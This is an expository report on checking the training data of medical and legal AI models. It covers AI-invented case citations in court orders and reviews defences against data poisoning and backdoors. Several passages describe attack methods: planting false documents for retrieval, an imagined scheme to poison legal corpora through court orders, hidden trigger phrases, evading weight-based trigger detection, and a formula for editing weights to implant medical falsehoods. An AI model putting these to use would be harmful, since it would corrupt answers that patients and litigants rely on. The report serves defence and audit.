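The best argument for relying on approved auditors is that they can inspect real patient records without making those records public. They may also be able to check more than the public could. An auditor working with a hospital can ask staff to compare a suspicious entry with the original scan, while someone who downloads a de-identified copy cannot trace the entry to a patient.

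The best argument against controlled access is that people nobody appointed to look are often the ones who find faults, as happened with the stroke and diabetes data. Approved auditors usually examine what someone has asked them to, and whoever grants access can refuse a request that raises an awkward question.

Under the Health Data Space, a member state can designate a hospital as a "trusted health data holder", which then assesses applications to use its own data and recommends a decision. A researcher who suspects that the hospital's records are faulty would first have to convince the hospital, although the access body makes the final decision and must publish its reasons for any refusal.

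Letting approved outsiders inspect identifiable patient records seems a good enough substitute for publishing them, if outsiders can apply without the developer's consent and are free to publish what they find. Publishing the records would expose patients permanently, and those with rare diseases would bear most of the risk. This reasoning does not apply to guidelines, exam questions or machine-written examples, which have no patients to protect. Cryptographic proofs might eventually also let outsiders check some facts about records they cannot see.

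The Health Data Space would largely meet both conditions, at least for researchers in Europe. The AI Act does not, because an outside researcher who suspects a fault in a medical device's training data can only ask an authority to check the data.

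## Legal models: court records, invented cases and official texts

Courts and legislatures publish much of what they write, so developers can train legal models on real documents without the long applications that patient records require. Lawyers and people who represent themselves use these models to find relevant law, summarise judgments and draft documents. But the public record is not always reliable. For example, judges have signed orders that cite cases an AI model made up.

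### What legal models learn from

Legal training data includes statutes, judgments, filings (the briefs and other papers that the parties submit) and commentary such as textbooks and articles. In countries such as the United States, a higher court's holding, the point of law it decided, binds lower courts in later cases. Filings and commentary have no legal force, but in pretraining a model learns to predict all four kinds of text in the same way. Filings can mislead a model even when everyone is honest, because each side describes the law as favourably to itself as it can.

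Peter Henderson and colleagues at Stanford released Pile of Law in 2022, with about 256 gigabytes of English text, including court opinions, contracts, regulations and legislative records. They used courts' rules on sealing and anonymising records as a guide to filtering training data. MultiLegalPile, from 2023, has 689 gigabytes in 24 languages. Harvard's Caselaw Access Project offers about 6.7 million American decisions, scanned from the law library's printed volumes.

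The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, runs CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, and RECAP, an archive of federal court documents. Much of RECAP comes from volunteers, whose browser extension shares copies of the documents they buy from PACER, the federal courts' paid system. The archive therefore favours cases that people wanted to read about. The Pile, the corpus used in the vaccine experiment, took its court opinions from CourtListener. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that the legal AI company Harvey used both collections to test AI-written briefs.

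Hicks notes that most American cases are in state courts, and no single system collects their filings. CourtListener has state court opinions and will soon add dockets and filings from five states. Until then, an open corpus will contain far more filings about federal law than about a topic like divorce in Georgia. If rare topics are easier to poison, narrow questions of state law may be among the easier targets.

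### Experiments with false law

There is little direct evidence about poisoning legal models. Researchers have fine-tuned models on bad legal answers and given them false legal documents, but nobody appears to have planted false law in a pretraining corpus and measured the result.

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports the closest experiment. It fine-tuned models on mixtures of correct and incorrect legal answers, then sorted 100 answers from each model into five classes. The table shows how many fell into the worst class, "dangerous/harmful".

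| Share of wrong training answers | Obviously wrong | Subtly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 0 |
| 75% | 37 | 9 |
| 90% | 87 | 76 |

When a quarter of the training answers were obviously wrong, only one in 100 of the model's answers was harmful. The paper did not test whether a model repeats a particular false rule, so these results are weak evidence about a small, targeted attack. The paper may also understate the harm from subtle errors, because graders can miss them.

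False documents can have a large effect on a model that reads them just before answering. For *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union act affects another, for example by repealing or correcting it. Seven models answered the questions with no documents, with the real acts, and with versions that another model had altered to suggest a wrong answer, for instance by changing a date or an exception. The prompt allowed the models to ignore misleading material. The researchers ran a similar test with medical exam questions. The table gives the accuracy of three of the models.

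| Model | EU law, no documents | EU law, real documents | EU law, altered documents | Medicine, no documents | Medicine, altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 62.6% | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 84.1% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 18.8% |

Each question had four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The two stronger models scored lower than that on EU law with the altered documents, which means the false text was leading them to wrong answers.

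Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models defer to false authority most in law, but their figures only partly support this. Five of the seven models lost more accuracy in medicine than in law, compared with their scores without documents. The exceptions were the two GPT-OSS models. The researchers studied partial alteration using the smaller of the two, and altering a fifth of the legal text lowered that model's accuracy to 35.7%, from 53.9% with no documents.

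In this experiment the researchers gave the documents directly to the models, whereas an attacker would have to get search software to fetch them. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a thesis on poisoning a database of building rules, describes an earlier method of doing this. The attacker starts each false passage with the question a user is expected to ask, so that the passage ranks highly when somebody asks that question. With five such passages per question, the attack had high success rates on several benchmarks.

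Genuine law can also mislead a model. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *J&H*, asked five models to name the crime in 3,323 Chinese cases, then added the statute for a similar crime that did not fit the facts. Accuracy fell by 3% to 31% of its original level. The statutes were authentic, so verifying them would not have prevented the drop. The models tested were older, such as GPT-3.5, so newer models may do better.

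### How invented cases get into court orders

Judges in many American state courts commonly have a lawyer for one side draft the order, as the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) explains. If the lawyer used a chatbot and did not check its citations, the judge may sign an order that relies on nonexistent cases.

Invented cases seem to have passed from a lawyer's citations into a court order in a Georgia divorce. The trial court's order, which refused to reopen the case, cited two invented decisions that the husband's lawyer had cited earlier. The wife pointed this out on appeal. Of the 15 citations in the lawyer's reply, seven were to invented cases and four were to real cases with no bearing on the point. The Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order on 30 June 2025 and fined the lawyer $2,500 (*Shahid v. Esaam*; Watkins, 2025). It made no finding about who had put the invented cases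 in the order.

The second case involved a life sentence. On 12 September 2025, a Georgia trial court denied Hannah Payne a new trial for murder in an order that a prosecutor had largely drafted. The order cited some cases that did not exist and others that did not support the point. The prosecutor admitted using AI without checking the citations. On 5 May 2026, the Georgia Supreme Court vacated the order, suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months, and barred lawyers for either side from drafting the new order (FindLaw, *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*). Anyone who collected the false order in the eight months before that decision would have had no correction to go with it. A month later, the state's Court of Appeals dealt with another lawyer-drafted order containing an invented authority, which it called "regrettable" (Berman, 2026, *Trial Court's Order Contained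 Hallucinated Mistake*).

False law can also come from a judge's own office. On 30 June 2025, a federal court in New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities case involving CorMedix. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* lists the opinion's errors, including made-up quotations and real cases with their outcomes reversed. Judge Neals withdrew the opinion on 23 July. In a letter, he explained that an intern had used ChatGPT without permission and that the court had released an early draft by mistake (Neals, 2025). He removed the opinion from public view so that nobody would rely on it.

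Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known count of such incidents. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the total as 2,334 cases worldwide on 23 November 2026. Eleven months earlier it was 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, so the count omits false citations that nobody noticed. Most entries concern a party's filings, and only a few concern a judge's or arbitrator's own text.

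The problem may be shrinking. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a decline he attributes largely to better AI models. But a model that stops inventing cases may still misdescribe real ones, and courts are less likely to notice those errors.

### How corrections spread or stop a falsehood

A court can spread an invented case while warning people about it. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York punished two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and attached one of the fake decisions to his opinion. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal databases, added the fake decision's full text and linked the cases it cited, some of which were also fake. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that within days both companies had replaced the text with an image. They now put a warning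 on decisions that discuss invented citations and do not link those citations.

The judge's opinion included a copy of the fake decision, watermarked "DO NOT CITE OR QUOTE AS LEGAL AUTHORITY". A program that extracts plain text for a training corpus could lose the watermark or separate it from the text it applies to.

The *Shahid* decision lists the fictitious cases by name and identifies them as fictitious, so a model trained on it has a chance to learn which cases are false. The decision is a better correction than the journal's retraction notice for the article that mentioned bixonimania, because that notice did not name the disease.

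### What an attacker could gain

Nothing suggests that the errors in these cases were attempts to corrupt an AI model, and nobody appears to have shown that a model learned false law from them. But someone could use the same route to corrupt a model deliberately.

Suppose a debt collection company sues thousands of people, most of whom have no lawyer. The company's lawyers draft the court orders and misdescribe a real case in them, so that it seems to shorten the time people have to object. Busy judges sign the orders, and few defendants appeal. If the orders end up in a training corpus, later defendants who consult a model trained on it might wrongly conclude from its answers that they have missed the deadline. The company would benefit each time, even in cases where its lawyers had filed nothing false.

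A court order carries more authority than a website comment and would probably pass a corpus's quality filters more easily. An attacker without a cooperating judge could start a lawsuit for a few hundred dollars and put a false statement in a filing. But court records show who filed a document and when, and a lawyer who did this would risk losing her licence. Most state trial court orders are also missing from open collections. For now, publishing false commentary on a website would be cheaper and safer.

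### Checking a false account of a real case

A careful attacker would misdescribe a real case instead of inventing one, because software can easily detect a case that doesn't exist. The Free Law Project's tool for developers compares every citation in a document with the more than 18 million citations in CourtListener and flags those it can't find.

Suppose an attacker has taught a model that in *Department of Transportation v. Franco's Pizza & Delicatessen* (1991), the Georgia Court of Appeals let the winner of an appeal recover lawyers' fees under a certain state statute. The case is real, but it held the opposite. In *Shahid*, the husband's lawyer had cited an invented case for the same false rule. A reader could check the model's answer as follows:

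1. She enters the citation, 200 Ga. App. 723, on CourtListener. It leads to a case with the right name, so this check finds nothing wrong.
2. She reads the passage on fees, on page 728. It says that the statute "does not authorize" them for appeals, so the model is wrong.
3. If she doubts the copy, she compares it with the court's official reports.
4. She looks up the case in a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision. It shows that the Georgia Supreme Court overruled the case in 1994. She then has to read the later decision to learn that this concerned a different point and left the rule on fees alone.

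The first two steps take a few minutes and cost nothing. Citators usually require a paid subscription, though the Free Law Project is testing a free one.

Suppose instead that the model has learned a false summary in which Georgia's courts have gradually come to let the winner of an appeal recover its costs. It could cite *Shahid*, a real case in which the court ordered the husband's lawyer to pay the wife $2,500. But the payment was a penalty under the court's own rules, and the court repeated in the same decision that the statute does not allow fees for appeals.

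To refute the summary, the reader would have to read every case it cites and look for those it omits. *Shahid* lists three, from 2006, 2009 and 2017, in which the Georgia Supreme Court confirmed the rule. A citation lookup would not reveal their absence, because it checks only the cases the summary mentions. If the summary covered 20 cases, checking it could take a lawyer a day or more.

Removing quotation marks also makes a false description harder to catch. In the Delaware dispute *Leiske v. Kidd*, a lawyer admitted in January 2026 that he had used AI on a brief without checking its citations, and filed a corrected version. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), the correction removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations but kept the inaccurate descriptions. A program that searches a judgment for quoted words would find nothing to check in the corrected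 brief. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether models can recognise false claims about real appeal decisions.

### Official texts and medical evidence

Law has an advantage over medicine because its texts have official versions. A legislature decides the wording of a statute, so a reader can check a quotation against the official text word for word. The US Government Publishing Office digitally signs federal statutes, and the European Union has signed its *Official Journal* since 2013, but many court opinions have no digital signature. A digital signature is a code that stops matching if anyone changes the file, so readers can use it to confirm that they have the text as the publisher issued it.

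No publisher can settle a medical question in this way. A health agency can sign its guideline on a drug, but the guideline becomes wrong if a later trial shows the drug is harmful.

Molfetta and colleagues make nearly the opposite comparison, describing medicine as grounded in "stable biological reality" and law as dependent on place, date and the rank of the source. They are right that a vote in parliament can change the law overnight but not how a drug works. It is easier to establish what a law says than whether a drug is safe, but quoting a law accurately may still give the wrong answer to a legal question.

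A reader cannot tell from an authentic legal text alone whether it still applies. A later act can repeal an earlier one without mentioning it, and a signed copy of the earlier act will look the same. On questions about these implicit repeals, Gemini's accuracy was 98.8% with the real documents and 4.7% with altered ones, so its answers depended heavily on the documents it was given. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that testers should check whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim for the relevant place, date and court.

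The curator of a legal corpus should therefore store this information with each document, along with any later decision that changed its status. Deleting every overruled case would remove some good law, such as the ruling on fees in *Franco's Pizza*.

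## What each verification method can establish

No official text settles whether a medical claim is true, so people who check a medical corpus have to combine several methods. Each can only establish something narrower, such as whether a file has changed or whether a developer trained a model on it.

A hypothetical fine-tuning corpus the size of MeditronFO's contains 533,888 examples, of which 250, or about one in 2,100, are poisoned. In a false-fact attack, the poisoned examples contain the claim that a drug known to cause birth defects is safe in pregnancy. In a trigger attack, they train the model to recommend one company's medicine whenever a question includes a certain phrase.

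### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes whenever the file does. If the curator publishes a hash of the corpus, a hospital can compute the hash of its downloaded copy and compare the two. If they match, the hospital has the file that the curator hashed.

Curators can also arrange hashes in a tree. They hash each example, then hash those hashes in pairs, and continue until one hash remains. For 533,888 examples this takes 20 rounds. Someone can then prove that an example belongs to the corpus by showing it with 20 hashes, without revealing any other example, which is useful when the examples are hospital notes.

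A digital signature can establish who published a file, which a hash alone cannot do because an attacker who replaces the file on a website can also replace the hash posted beside it. The curator computes the signature from the hash and a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. To pass off another file as the curator's, an attacker would have to steal the secret key or persuade people to trust the wrong public key.

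Checking a file's hash or signature takes minutes and needs only the file, the published hash or signature, and, for signatures, a public key from a trustworthy source. These checks can detect changes made after the curator computed the hash, such as someone swapping 250 examples on a download site. They can't detect 250 poisoned examples that were already in the file, because every copy will match the hash and every signature will be valid.

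A provenance record has the same limit, but it becomes useful once somebody finds a poisoned example. If the record shows who contributed the example, the curator can retrieve everything else from that contributor and may find the other 249 examples in an afternoon. This works less well if the attacker used several accounts.

### Reading a random sample

Reading examples is the most direct way to find false content, and it requires access to the text and somebody who knows the subject. If a share p of the corpus is poisoned and a reviewer reads n random examples, the chance that at least one of them is poisoned is:

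1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this to the hypothetical corpus and to a much larger one in which 0.001% of the data is poisoned, as in the vaccine experiment.

| Examples read | Chance at a share of 0.047% | Chance at a share of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.8% | 0.06% |
| 600 | 24% | 0.6% |
| 6,400 | 95% | 6% |
| 300,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The clinician who checked part of MeditronFO read 60 examples. At five minutes each, checking 6,400 examples would take about 530 hours, or three and a half months of full-time work, and checking 300,000 would take about 14 years.

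The formula allows the reviewer to draw the same example twice. For sampling without repeats, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, give an exact version, where N is the size of the corpus and k is the number of poisoned examples:

1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the hypothetical corpus, this lowers the 6,400 to about 6,360, so the simpler formula is good enough.

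Both formulas hold only if the reviewer recognises every poisoned example she reads. If she recognises only half, she has to read about 12,800 examples for the same 95% chance.

She also has to distinguish poison from ordinary mistakes. If she rejected examples at the rate in the MeditronFO check, she would reject about 1,070 of the 6,400. Only about three of those would be poisoned, and each of the three might look like another careless answer. She would be more likely to notice the attack if she grouped the rejected examples by subject and saw the same false claim about the same drug three times.

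### Choosing what to read

Targeted sampling can greatly reduce the work. Suppose 2,000 examples mention the drug in question, including all 250 poisoned ones. Then 12.5% of them are poisoned, and reading 23 gives a 95% chance of drawing at least one poisoned example. A clinician who doesn't know which drug to suspect could list 100 high-risk topics and read 23 examples on each, or 2,300 in total. She would miss an attack on a topic not on her list.

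Sampling by source works in a similar way. If all 250 poisoned examples came from one contributor who supplied 5,000, they make up 5% of that contributor's examples, and reading 59 of those is enough. An auditor can also use software to group examples that make similar claims, then read one from each large group. The 250 poisoned examples could form such a group if they all reworded one claim, but so could honest questions based on the same guideline.

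Xia and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of targeting in a different setting, the audit of a training run. At each step of a run, a program feeds the model a batch of examples and adjusts its parameters. The researchers tampered with 5 or 10 steps out of 100, then ranked the steps by how unusual their records looked. They directed about 80% of the checks at the 15 most unusual steps and spread the rest at random.

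When the tampering changed the size of the adjustments, the targeted audits needed 12 checks instead of 37 to have at least a 90% chance of selecting one of 5 altered steps, and 6 instead of 20 when 10 steps were altered. Auditing took 49% and 67% less time, respectively. When the tampering skipped adjustments, none of the altered steps ranked among the 15 most unusual, so the targeted audit needed 46 checks instead of 37 and took 38% longer.

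The researchers calculated how many checks to make using their knowledge of which steps they had altered, and a real auditor would not have that knowledge. The result is still a good reason to choose part of any targeted sample at random, because a clinician who reads only about high-risk drugs cannot find poisoned data elsewhere.

### Software that looks for triggers

Older programs for detecting triggers look for words that don't fit their surroundings. They do poorly when the trigger is an ordinary medical word. Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, developed a method that measures a word's influence instead of its oddness:

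1. The defender trains a small temporary model on part of the data.
2. The defender picks an answer that an attacker might want, such as a diagnosis of high blood pressure, and collects every training example with that answer.
3. The program removes each word in turn and records how much the temporary model's score for the answer falls.
4. It averages these falls for each word across all the examples that contain it.
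5. It deletes the examples that contain the most influential words, and the defender trains the real model on the rest.

In symbols, the influence of word w is the average of:

f(x) − f(x without w)

Here f(x) is the temporary model's score for the chosen answer to example x. The method requires the whole training set and increases training time by 19% to 32%.

SCOUT was tested on two medical attacks. In one, the word "fever" made a diagnosis model more likely to predict high blood pressure. In the other, words about eyesight made a medical chatbot recommend a particular clinic and add a booking link. The table shows how often each trigger worked with no defence, with an older defence called ONION that looks for out-of-place words, and with SCOUT.

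| Attack | Model | No defence | ONION | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | DistilBERT | 94% | 73% | 31% |
| Fever | MobileBERT | 96% | 68% | 25% |
| Fever | RoBERTa-tiny | 69% | 51% | 28% |
| Clinic referral | DialoGPT-medium | 100% | 78% | 23% |
| Clinic referral | Pythia-1B | 90% | 82% | 52% |

This is a clear improvement, but the triggers still worked between a quarter and half of the time after the defence. Afane and colleagues write that SCOUT consistently beat the alternatives, but two older defences did slightly better against the fever attack on RoBERTa-tiny.

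The test conditions also differ greatly from those in the hypothetical corpus. The attackers poisoned 5% to 10% of the examples, at least 100 times the share considered here, and none of the models had much more than a billion parameters. With the much smaller share in the hypothetical corpus, the trigger might affect the temporary model too weakly to stand out. The defender must also guess which answer the attacker wants. That is feasible with 22 possible diagnoses, as in the fever test, but much harder when the answers are free text.

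### Why false facts are harder to detect

SCOUT works when a word has more influence on an answer than it should. In a trigger attack, a phrase with no medical relevance determines which medicine the model recommends. In a false-fact attack, the answer about pregnancy is false, but the drug's name determines it just as it would in an unpoisoned example, so there is no excess influence for SCOUT to detect.

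Fendley and colleagues describe attacks that alter only the answers and leave the questions unchanged, which they treat as having an "identity trigger". Searching the questions for a suspicious phrase will not detect these attacks, because the attacker has not added one.

Software needs medical knowledge from outside the corpus, such as a knowledge graph, to catch a plausible falsehood. Checking against this knowledge produces false alarms and leaves gaps. Another language model could also judge the examples, but it may have learned the same falsehood.

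### Repeating the training

A hospital could check a corpus thoroughly and still receive a model trained on different data. The most direct way to check for this is to repeat the training on the same corpus and see whether it produces the same model.

Repeating an ordinary training run does not reliably produce identical weights, because computers round their results and the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example in which one Nvidia processor returns 0 and another returns 0.0020 for the same calculation. An auditor who repeats a run and gets slightly different weights can't tell whether rounding or tampering caused the difference.

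*OPEN-1B* solved this by fixing the order of all the data and of every addition, and by publishing a hash for each step. Anyone can repeat a step, even on a laptop, and check whether the result matches exactly. The model has 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens. Training took almost a month on 48 processors and cost about five times as much as a well-optimised ordinary run.

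At the speeds the developers report, one of those processors would need about two and a half years to repeat the whole run, so the developers want many volunteers to check different steps. Partly because of the extra cost, the model was trained on about a tenth as much text as a comparable OLMo model, and it scores worse on standard tests.

Repeating the training can expose undisclosed data. If the developer secretly added 250 poisoned examples, the affected steps would produce different hashes. But if those examples are in the published corpus, every step matches, and the audit confirms only that the model was trained on them.

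### Checking only some of the steps

Xia and colleagues designed their system for clients who pay another company to fine-tune a model. The company records a hash after each step and seals the records before the auditor chooses which steps to repeat. In one 100-step test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers falsified two reports and skipped one adjustment. A random audit of ten steps stopped after finding one of the false reports. Separate checks aimed at the other two faults found both.

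The auditor needs the data, the model's saved states, and matching hardware and software. The recording made training 13% to 50% slower for models with 7 billion parameters, and repeated steps matched exactly in models with up to 14 billion. The method explicitly does not cover harmful examples already in the agreed dataset.

Checking a few steps can also miss a small insertion. With 32 examples per step, one pass through the hypothetical corpus takes 16,684 steps, and 250 undisclosed examples fit into 8 of them. Repeating 100 steps chosen at random would give only a 5% chance of including at least one of those 8. A 95% chance would require repeating about 5,200 steps, or 31% of the run. If the developer had spread the examples over 250 steps, repeating about 200 would give the same 95% chance.

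A company could also record clean batches while training on poisoned ones. Comparing the recorded batches with the agreed corpus wouldn't reveal this, but repeating an affected training step would.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine occasional repeats with fast "behavioral fingerprints" of the model, and report little extra work for the trainer. They tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Their method can also show whether particular data was left out, which would be useful if a curator found the 250 poisoned examples and the developer promised to train a new model without them.

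Other methods look for signs that a model has memorised parts of the stated corpus. *OVIG* (2026) points out that memorisation is evidence of exposure to the data but doesn't establish that the developer followed the stated procedure. A developer could train on every example in the corpus and then make a small, targeted change.

### Proofs that keep the data private

Repeating a training step requires the examples used in it, which is a problem when they are patients' notes. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. A hospital might use one to prove that it produced a model by running a stated program on a dataset with a published hash.

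Proving every step of training is still far too slow for language models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needs 882 seconds per step for an image network with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving the 16,684 steps above would take 170 days for a network about 7,000 times smaller than Apertus-70B.

Liang and colleagues' method proves a model's test scores, which takes much less computation. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, which works somewhat like a hash, and the auditor then chooses test texts. The developer proves how the committed model scores on them without revealing the weights. Because the weights are already fixed, the developer can't adjust the model to suit the test.

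Generating the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it takes under half a second. The researchers calculated these times by adding up the times for separate operations, each tested on a 512-token text, and did not time a complete proof.

The method proves nothing about which data the developer used, although its name stands for "proof of training". It would help to expose the false claim about the drug only if the auditor's texts covered that drug's safety in pregnancy, and it would expose a trigger only if those texts happened to contain the trigger phrase.

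*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) aims to link a medical model to an approved private dataset. An authority signs a description of the dataset. The company then proves that it holds a valid signature, that it correctly calculated the difference between its model's weights and the base model's, and that it correctly derived a number from this difference and the signed description. A final part ties the proof to one question and answer. The system was tested on a model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 800 questions about medical research.

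The system does not seem to require the company to have trained on the dataset. The calculation works for any set of weights, so a company could apparently obtain a signed dataset, train on something else and still produce a valid proof. In the formal security analysis, an attack succeeds only if the company forges a signature on a dataset description. The system may therefore establish only that somebody approved a dataset, not that the model learned from it.

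The reported times also need checking. Namazi and colleagues give the same three times for models with 8, 16 and 32 layers as for one, two and three datasets, which suggests a copying error.

| Source | What it checks | Largest model tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OPEN-1B* | Any step of pretraining | 1.6 billion parameters | About 5 times ordinary training |
| Xia and colleagues | Selected steps of fine-tuning | 14 billion for repeated steps, 7 billion for a full audit | Training 13% to 50% slower at 7 billion |
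| Liu and Sharma | Training and the data used or left out | 2 billion | Described as minimal for the trainer |
| Liang and colleagues | A fixed model's score on chosen texts | 13 billion | 131 seconds at 13 billion |
| Namazi and colleagues | A signed dataset description and the change in weights | 8 billion | About 1.5 seconds |

### Tracing an answer to training text

A doctor who notices that the finished model calls the drug safe in pregnancy can search a public corpus for the drug's name and may find all 250 poisoned examples. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for tracing a model's answers through trillions of training tokens, which makes such a search possible for a fully open pretraining corpus as well as the smaller fine-tuning set.

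A matching passage shows that the text was available to the model, but not that it caused the answer. The words "safe in pregnancy" might match thousands of honest passages about other drugs. A model can also learn a claim from one wording and repeat it in another, so that a search for the exact words finds nothing.

A stronger test is to remove the suspected examples, repeat the fine-tuning and ask the question again. This is feasible for MeditronFO, but repeating the pretraining of a large base model usually isn't.

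*Prototype Language Models* (2026) proposes designing models to make tracing easier. Each prediction passes through a set of stored patterns, or prototypes, and an auditor can see which ones contributed to it. So far this works for single tokens, and linking a whole answer to its source document remains a goal for later work.

Tracing starts from a wrong answer, so someone has to notice one first. It also can't continue into closed training data, such as that of the model that generated MeditronFO's examples.

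### Searching a finished model for triggers

A hospital that downloads a model may have no access to its training data. It can still look for a trigger in the model itself. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, does this without running the suspect model. The method requires the suspect's weights, the base model's weights and about five clean models fine-tuned from the same base:

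1. The program subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves the changes made by fine-tuning.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly those changes act on that token in the model's early layers.
3. It does the same for the clean models and calculates how far the suspect's score for each token lies above the clean average, in standard deviations.
4. It discards punctuation and short fragments, then names the highest-scoring token.

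The comparison with clean models is essential because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task. The raw rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

In one test, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with a user's wrong answer about a country's capital. The program picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. Across two kinds of small model, it identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. With an adjustment for differences in training, it flagged none of the 6 clean models.

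These samples are small, so the 95% Wilson intervals are wide, running from 78% to 100% for the detection rate and from 0% to 39% for the false-alarm rate. Both kinds of model had about 360 million parameters, roughly 1/200 as many as Apertus-70B.

An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar trained backdoored models with a penalty for producing the telltale score, and the program did not find the trigger in any of the eight. The backdoors still worked every time, and the models' ordinary accuracy did not fall. A clean result therefore does not prove that a model has no trigger.

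Khilar also reports results for other methods. One that runs the suspect model under 510 different settings found 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. Methods that only classify a model as clean or poisoned from its weights can do well on small models but get worse as models get larger. On a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, one method's score fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion.

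There may be no complete solution. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who sets the weights of certain simple networks directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Khilar argues that an attacker who can only poison the training data has less freedom, so their backdoors may be detectable.

Finding a trigger also doesn't remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the weights the program examines to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. A hospital could block the trigger phrase while the developer trains a new model, but close variants might work too.

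### Asking the model about known facts

A tester can find the false claim about the drug by questioning the model, but a search for triggers won't find it. For example, she could have a program ask the model about each drug on an official list of drugs with pregnancy warnings, then compare the answers with the list. She wouldn't need the model's weights or training data.

This test works regardless of how the falsehood got into the model, including through undisclosed data. It misses any subject that isn't on the list, and a correct answer to a direct question doesn't rule out damage to related decisions, as the experiment with false capitals showed. It would also miss the trigger attack unless the tester happened to use the trigger phrase.

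### Changes made after training

A perfect corpus and a faithful training run do not guarantee that the file a hospital downloads is sound, because someone can edit the model's weights after training. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* demonstrated this in 2024 with models of 6 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers planted false facts by editing 1.1% of the weights, all in one layer.

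Such a layer turns a list of numbers k, which represents a subject such as insulin, into another list v, which represents what the model has learned about it. The layer's weights form a table of numbers, W, and v = Wk. The attacker finds a new list, v*, that makes the model complete a sentence falsely, then replaces W with:

W* = W + (v* − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk)

The method produces the list u by adjusting k to disturb other subjects as little as possible. Multiplying both sides by k gives W*k = v*, so the layer now returns the false association for insulin. The model might then call insulin a treatment for low blood sugar, a condition insulin would make worse.

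The altered models repeated the falsehoods even when the researchers reworded the questions. The method also planted falsehoods more reliably than fine-tuning on the false statements, with less effect on unrelated answers. In a separate test, the researchers targeted facts behind medical licensing questions, and an altered version of Llama 3 36% of the time gave a different answer from the original model.

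The corpus would still match its hash after such an attack, but comparing the downloaded model's hash with the official copy's would reveal the change, as the researchers suggest. This works if someone altered the file on its way to the hospital, but not if an insider altered it before the developer computed the official hash. For a model like *OPEN-1B*, repeating the training would reveal the insider's change, because the auditor can compare the released weights with those the published steps produce.

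The hash also changes for legitimate reasons, such as when a hospital compresses the model to fit its computers or fine-tunes it on local notes. Each new version needs its own hash and a record of who changed it and how. The 2024 study proposes a permanent log of such changes, with automated medical tests and approval by clinicians before anyone accepts an update. The researchers had not tried these measures on a large scale.

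### Methods and faults compared

The table shows which faults each method could reveal in the hypothetical corpus or a model trained on it.

| Method | False fact in the corpus | Trigger in the corpus | Corpus altered after publication | Undisclosed training data | Weights altered after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash or signature of the corpus | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Provenance record | Helps to find the rest after one example | Helps to find the rest after one example | No | No | No |
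| Reading a sample | If the reader draws and recognises an example | If the reader draws and recognises an example | Only by chance | No | No |
| Software that looks for triggers | No | Often in small tests with much more poison | Triggers only | No | No |
| Repeating the training | No | No | If the developer trained on the altered copy | If the auditor repeats an affected step | If the auditor compares the final weights |
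| Zero-knowledge proof of a score | If the test covers the fact | If the test contains the trigger | No | Only through its effect on the score | If the company has to prove the altered model's score |
| Tracing an answer | After someone notices a wrong answer | After someone notices a wrong answer | No | A missing source may be a clue | A missing source may be a clue |
| Searching the model for triggers | No | Often in small models, unless the attacker evades the search | No | Triggers only | Triggers only, and not reliably |
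| Asking about known facts | If the list covers the fact | Only if a question contains the trigger | No | If it changed a fact on the list | If it changed a fact on the list |
| Hash of the model file | No | No | No | No | If the official hash predates the change |
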